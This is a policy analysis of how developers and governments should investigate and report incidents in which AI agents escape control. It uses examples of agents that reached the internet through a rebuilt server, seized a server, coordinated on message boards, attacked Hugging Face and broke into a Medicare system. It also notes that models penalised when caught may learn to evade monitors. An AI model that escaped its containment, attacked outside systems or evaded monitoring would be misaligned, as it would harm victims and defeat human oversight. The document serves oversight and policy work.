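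OpenAI's restart in July shows why those steps matter. The company had rebuilt the seized server, removed a shared password and blocked the route that the agents had used. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed, so the repair would have appeared to work. About 35 hours later, agents were on the internet again, and that afternoon they set up a new message board. The repair had blocked one route, but the agents still faced impossible tasks and still tended to search for ways around them.

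If an incident happens in training, the developer also has to avoid recovery procedures that reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time, which the agencies warn against. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it could make the behaviour harder to detect, because the model may learn to avoid the monitor. Rebuilding a server doesn't remove habits already in the model's weights. The research agents at Hugging Face had trained during the weeks when the first message board was open.

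### Signs of a poor analysis

Developers should establish the root cause and not only fix the weakness that the agent exploited, according to the summary of the October practices in the Russian-language article *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026). The most common shortcut is to stop after finding the technical flaw. A misconfigured network explains how an agent could reach a stranger's computer, but not why the agent attacked it. TechRadar's contributor notes that Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures and the software around its models for its July incidents. Those failures were real, but Anthropic's later replay of the Mythos 5 run showed that they were not the whole explanation.

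An analysis can also fail by discussing only the model's motives. People built the impossible tasks, gave many agents the same password and decided in June that the tests could continue. A complete report covers these decisions along with the agents' behaviour.

Officials should also look at where the account begins. If a report on the Hugging Face attack began on 8 July, it would leave out the agents' first message board in May and the seizure of the server in June. Officials can also check whether the proposed cause explains why some agents behaved well. Over 90 percent of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined the attack, which leaves up to about 50 that did not. If every agent had the same training and saw the same messages, investigators should try to find out what was different about those few.

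Finally, the promised fixes should be specific enough for an outsider to test. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes of being paged that an alert is false, and a regulator could check that with a drill. The company also claims its new monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. A fairer test would use an incident the monitor's designers had never seen.

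## Who receives reports and what makes companies file them

From January 2027, a developer may have to report a single incident to authorities in three US states and in Brussels. The reporting laws do not require the developer to tell the victim. The authorities differ in what they can do with a report.

### The authorities

California's Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, finds that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The state's Attorney General can act when a company breaks the law but has no clear mandate otherwise. If a developer promptly reported an alarming incident and then resumed the same test, neither would have an obvious way to stop it.

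New York has set up a specialist body, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT). Large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, DIGIT will review their safety frameworks with help from a new $55 million evaluation centre at Binghamton University. The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of the three, since it can demand information and impose fines.

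The US federal government has not decided who should receive reports. The October practices invite developers to share information voluntarily with NIST, the NSA and CISA, while under the two House bills reports would go to the Department of Commerce. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Emil Michael is designing another process at the Pentagon for the Super Intelligence Force, and the task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, said in October that mandatory reporting was under consideration. CISA, which will receive companies' cyberattack reports under CIRCIA, has no seat on the task force. Experts interviewed for Geller's (2026) *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* said the agency's absence could hamper work with critical infrastructure operators.

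All these offices need staff who can read an agent's logs, and they compete for those staff with the companies they oversee. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists one contributor who has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one who has joined Anthropic and one who has joined OpenAI.

### A break-in in Australia

OpenAI had no duty under the state laws to report the Medicare break-in, because it injured nobody. All three states' laws would cover a similar break-in in 2027 if the agent altered a record and an Australian patient received the wrong treatment and was injured as a result, because that would be loss of control causing bodily injury.

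| Recipient | Medicare break-in, 2026 | Similar break-in with an injured patient, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No duty | Report within 15 days |
| New York's DIGIT | Law not in force | Report within 72 hours, if the model has a link to the state |
| Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General | Law not in force | Report within 72 hours |
| EU AI Office | Doubtful: no known effect in Europe | Doubtful for the same reason |
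| NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Services Australia | No duty under these laws | No duty under these laws |
| Australian government | No duty under these laws | Only if danger to life continues, and perhaps not then |

The developer would have to send reports about the patient to four American offices, none of which could help. The entry for the Australian government is uncertain because the states' 24-hour notice goes to an "appropriate" authority, and either an Australian or an American police force might qualify.

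The recipients also have no duty to forward reports. California may share a report with other American authorities, and the NSA works closely with Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, so a warning could reach the Australian government informally. Even a warning sent directly to the affected agency in September took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

A statute could fill this gap by requiring the developer to notify the victim and the national cybersecurity agency of the victim's country. The main objection is that some governments might use the notice to exploit a security hole before the victim closed it. The developer could therefore tell a foreign agency who the victim is and what intrusion is suspected, but send the technical details only to the victim.

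Foreign governments would also have to decide who receives the notice. The UK announced in October that its cybersecurity centre and UK AISI were considering how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). *Trust but Verify* predicts that many governments will want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. If each government writes its own form, the four American filings will be a small share of the reports companies file.

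### One entry point or several

If all reports went to one place, engineers would fill in one form during an emergency, and officials would see every developer's incidents together. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, has called for a national database for this reason. Its US director, Caroline Jeanmarie, told Bloomberg Government that companies could investigate a shared root cause if they saw several related incidents (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025). A draft federal bill known as GAAIA would have one federal centre oversee incident reports and audits, according to the law firm Haug Partners.

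But the response then depends on one office, which may lack staff, read its messages once a day as Services Australia did, or come under political pressure to leave a company alone. If a state receives the same report, its officials can ask why nobody has acted and enforce their own law.

It would be better to have one form that goes to several recipients at once. Under CIRCIA, a partial precedent, a company can skip its report to CISA if it has reported to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA (National Law Review). But agencies may put off signing these agreements. An AI statute could instead require the first recipient to forward the form within an hour and send the developer a receipt listing everyone who has it. Stolen credentials and details of unrepaired flaws should go only to offices that will act on them, because each extra copy could leak.

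### Who has to file

The state laws require the frontier developer to report, but the developer may not be the first to know about an incident. In July, agents run by UK AISI targeted a software project on GitHub, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute saw the alarm, GitHub held the accounts, and the developers knew how the models had been trained. In Anthropic's incidents, an outside partner had built the test environments.

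EU law addresses part of this problem. A business that uses a high-risk AI system must tell the provider immediately if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to Agent Liability EU, a compliance website. That duty would not reach most general-purpose agents in testing. A reporting law for control incidents could divide the work as follows:

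| Party | What it can usually see | Suggested duty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training, related models and similar incidents elsewhere | File whenever it learns that its model was involved, and write the follow-up report |
| Outside evaluator | The instructions, the test network and the agent's actions | Stop the agent and file the first notice if it learns first |
| Deployer (a business that uses the agent) | Effects on its own systems and customers | The same as the evaluator |
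| Cloud provider | Accounts, traffic and bills, but often not the agent's task | Preserve records, and report an agent it finds running without a customer's authority |

The first party to reasonably believe that a reportable incident has occurred would file, and the others would add what they know under the same case number. Each party should remain responsible for filing until it has a receipt for the first notice. Otherwise, the developer and the evaluator could each assume that the other had filed.

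Cloud providers should have the narrowest reporting duty. A general duty to look for misbehaving agents would push them to read their customers' data, and they could rarely tell an authorised agent from an escaped one. But if anyone can download a model's weights, the operator and the cloud provider may be the only parties with records of an incident.

Evaluators have a commercial reason not to report a developer, because the developer can stop hiring them. A reporting duty on evaluators, like the one in Anthropic's draft bill, works best if the law also requires outside evaluation. Otherwise, a developer can avoid the risk of a report by not using evaluators.

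### Candour and liability

A frank report on the Hugging Face attack would state that OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alarm on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop the tests. Other developers could learn from this to take similar alarms more seriously, but Hugging Face's lawyers could use it to argue that OpenAI ignored a warning. OpenAI's own lawyers would therefore have a strong reason to cut it from the draft.

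Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Bloomberg Government in 2025 that incident reporting could invite litigation. Jeanmarie replied that reporting reduces that risk, because a company that takes part and acts on what it learns has written evidence of due diligence. Both can be right, since a long record of reporting may help a company show that it is generally careful, but one damaging admission can still lose it a particular case. Its lawyers will edit reports with that risk in mind.

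Legislatures can use several protections, alone or together:

- **No admission of fault.** The European Commission takes this position on reports under the AI Act. A company can then deny that filing was a confession, but the facts in the report may still hurt it.
- **Exemption from public-records laws.** California's exemption keeps incident reports from journalists and competitors, but it also prevents victims and researchers from checking them.
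- **Limits on use.** A law can bar regulators or courts from using the report itself as evidence against the company. Moran's bill contains limits of this type.
- **Immunity.** A law can cancel some of the company's liability for the event in exchange for openness. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this approach a "carrot", in contrast to the "stick" of ordinary lawsuits.

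Purpose limits can also apply to whoever receives the information. A House amendment on AI security, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, would give organisations that receive information one of its legal protections only if they use the information for AI security and have internal controls against other uses.

The serious objection to these protections is that they shield negligence, because a company that ignored an alarm could make the best evidence of its carelessness unusable by filing a report. A reporting law should therefore protect the report but not the conduct it describes. Hugging Face could still demand OpenAI's logs and question its staff in court, and a regulator could still fine OpenAI based on that evidence. Immunity would prevent this, so the law should not offer it for incidents that harm outsiders.

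Even limits on use may force victims to pay lawyers to uncover facts that the company has already written down. Hugging Face could probably afford that, but the volunteers who run a small wiki could not. The authority should therefore give victims the part of the report that concerns their systems. A developer should lose the protection if it files late without good reason, lies, or deliberately leaves out an earlier warning.

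### Aviation's confidential scheme

The US aviation scheme that NASA runs shows how a legislature can draw these limits. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics voluntarily report their own mistakes to it. Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations bars the FAA from using those reports in enforcement. The bar does not cover information about accidents or crimes, which the scheme excludes.

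The FAA can still prove a violation from other evidence, such as radar data. Under its advisory circular on the scheme, it then waives the penalty if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

An AI version with the same exclusions would suit near-misses. An engineer could report that a test nearly reached the internet without ending a colleague's career. This version would not cover the attack on Hugging Face or the Medicare break-in, because those affected outsiders and so resemble accidents. Nor would it protect a company that restarted a test after a clear warning, since the restart was deliberate.

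Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. There are many thousands of pilots, so it is hard to tell who wrote a report once NASA removes the name. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of the test or the model would often identify the company. The scheme would still be worth having if it protected individual engineers from punishment, even when readers could guess their employer.

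### The November recommendation on liability

In November 2026, several outlets reported that the White House had offered AI companies relief from liability if they reported incidents. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post by the software company Emergent, describes a 12-month "safe harbor" for such companies. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk relays a similar account from Bloomberg, which relied on an unnamed official.

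The task force's statement of 13 November does not support that description. *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks* (Uren, 2026) quotes the statement and explains that the proposed leniency is for organisations hit by AI-powered attacks. *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* (Geller) also describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. The task force argues that protections that were reasonable a short time ago may no longer be enough, and that strict enforcement could discourage victims from reporting. The relief would therefore have helped an American company in Hugging Face's position, but not OpenAI as the developer of the attacking agents.

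The confusion may come from the task force's 12 November meeting, which covered both subjects. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, reports that Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The group separately discussed how banks, energy companies and other infrastructure providers could report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

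The recommendation is also weaker than a safe harbour. The task force encouraged federal agencies to hold back for at least 12 months, but it cannot bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so developers should not rely on the recommendation when deciding whether to report. For control incidents, the recommendation is useful mainly because victims who report freely can expose attacks that a developer has missed or hidden.

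### Fines

The largest state fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies that would pay them. The table compares the maximum penalties with the annual revenue of two hypothetical developers, one at the $500 million threshold for a large developer and the other at $50 billion.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.002% |
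| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.002%, then 0.006% |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 3% | 3% |

The larger company would earn $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. Its maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's. Small frontier developers in New York and Illinois face no fine for failing to report.

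A fixed fine also gives a company that has missed the deadline little reason to file the next day. The two House bills would give it one by setting daily penalties. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare break-in to the Department of Commerce on 10 September, when it emailed Services Australia, it would have been 26 days late under the FRONTIER Act, with a maximum penalty of $26 million, and 22 days late under Moran's bill, with a maximum of $44 million.

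Very high fines could discourage companies from looking for old incidents, which is how OpenAI found the Medicare break-in. The penalty should therefore depend on how long the company waited to report the incident after it knew, or should have known, about it, and not on the incident's age. Fines also deter only companies that expect an authority to find out. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $250,000.

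### Reports that do not depend on the developer

OpenAI and other developers disclosed some of the 2026 incidents only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. An authority that accepted reports only from developers would not have learned of those cases until the press covered them. California's office is not required to review reports from the public, but it should at least check each one against the developers' filings.

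Victims often cannot tell whose agent attacked them, so the public form should ask only for what they saw, when it happened and which addresses or accounts appeared in their logs. Officials could then ask developers whether they recognise the details. Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the July attackers in much the same way.

#### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal incidents that never left the developer's servers. SB 53 protects any employee who tells the authorities that the company failed to report a critical safety incident, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe so. Employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents can also report catastrophic risks even when nobody has broken the law. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who reported every month and brief the board every quarter.

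These protections share the weaknesses of SB 53's definitions. An engineer who told the Attorney General about the seizure of OpenAI's server would have had to argue that SB 53 required a report, or that the event endangered more than 50 lives or $1 billion in property. The engineer might instead have relied on California's general whistleblower law and argued that the agents broke another law, such as one against computer crime, but few people would want to risk their jobs on either argument.

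LawAI identifies other gaps in SB 53. The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although developers rely on them for much of their safety testing. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for other violations of the law, though an employee can also sue for damages. A reporting statute should protect everyone who works on or tests a model, and it should cover reports of any control incident without requiring people to estimate how many deaths it could cause.

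Rewarding whistleblowers can bring out evidence that protecting them alone does not. Under the US False Claims Act, an insider can sue a contractor on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. In November 2026, two defence and aerospace companies agreed to pay $13 million over alleged cybersecurity failings after a whistleblower sued, according to Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026). An AI developer with government contracts could face a similar suit if it broke a contractual duty to report incidents. Rewards also attract weak claims, so an authority would need staff to screen them.

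#### Auditors

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. The White House's September accord also provides for outside audits, but companies signed it voluntarily (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has said the government will not simply wait for companies to vouch for their own work (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

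A yearly audit comes too late to warn a victim, but it can show whether a developer reports what it finds. The auditor could take a random sample of security alarms, check how staff resolved each one and compare the serious cases with the reports filed. If the sample had included OpenAI's alarm of 27 June, the auditor would have found that staff decided to continue the tests and that nine days later there was an unauthorised administrator on the company's server.

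The auditor needs to choose the sample and see the original logs, because a company that selects its own examples can leave out the embarrassing ones. The authority also needs power to follow up on reports. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and that mandatory reporting should come with the power to investigate serious incidents. Officials could then inspect the records themselves when a victim, an employee or an auditor contradicts the developer's report.
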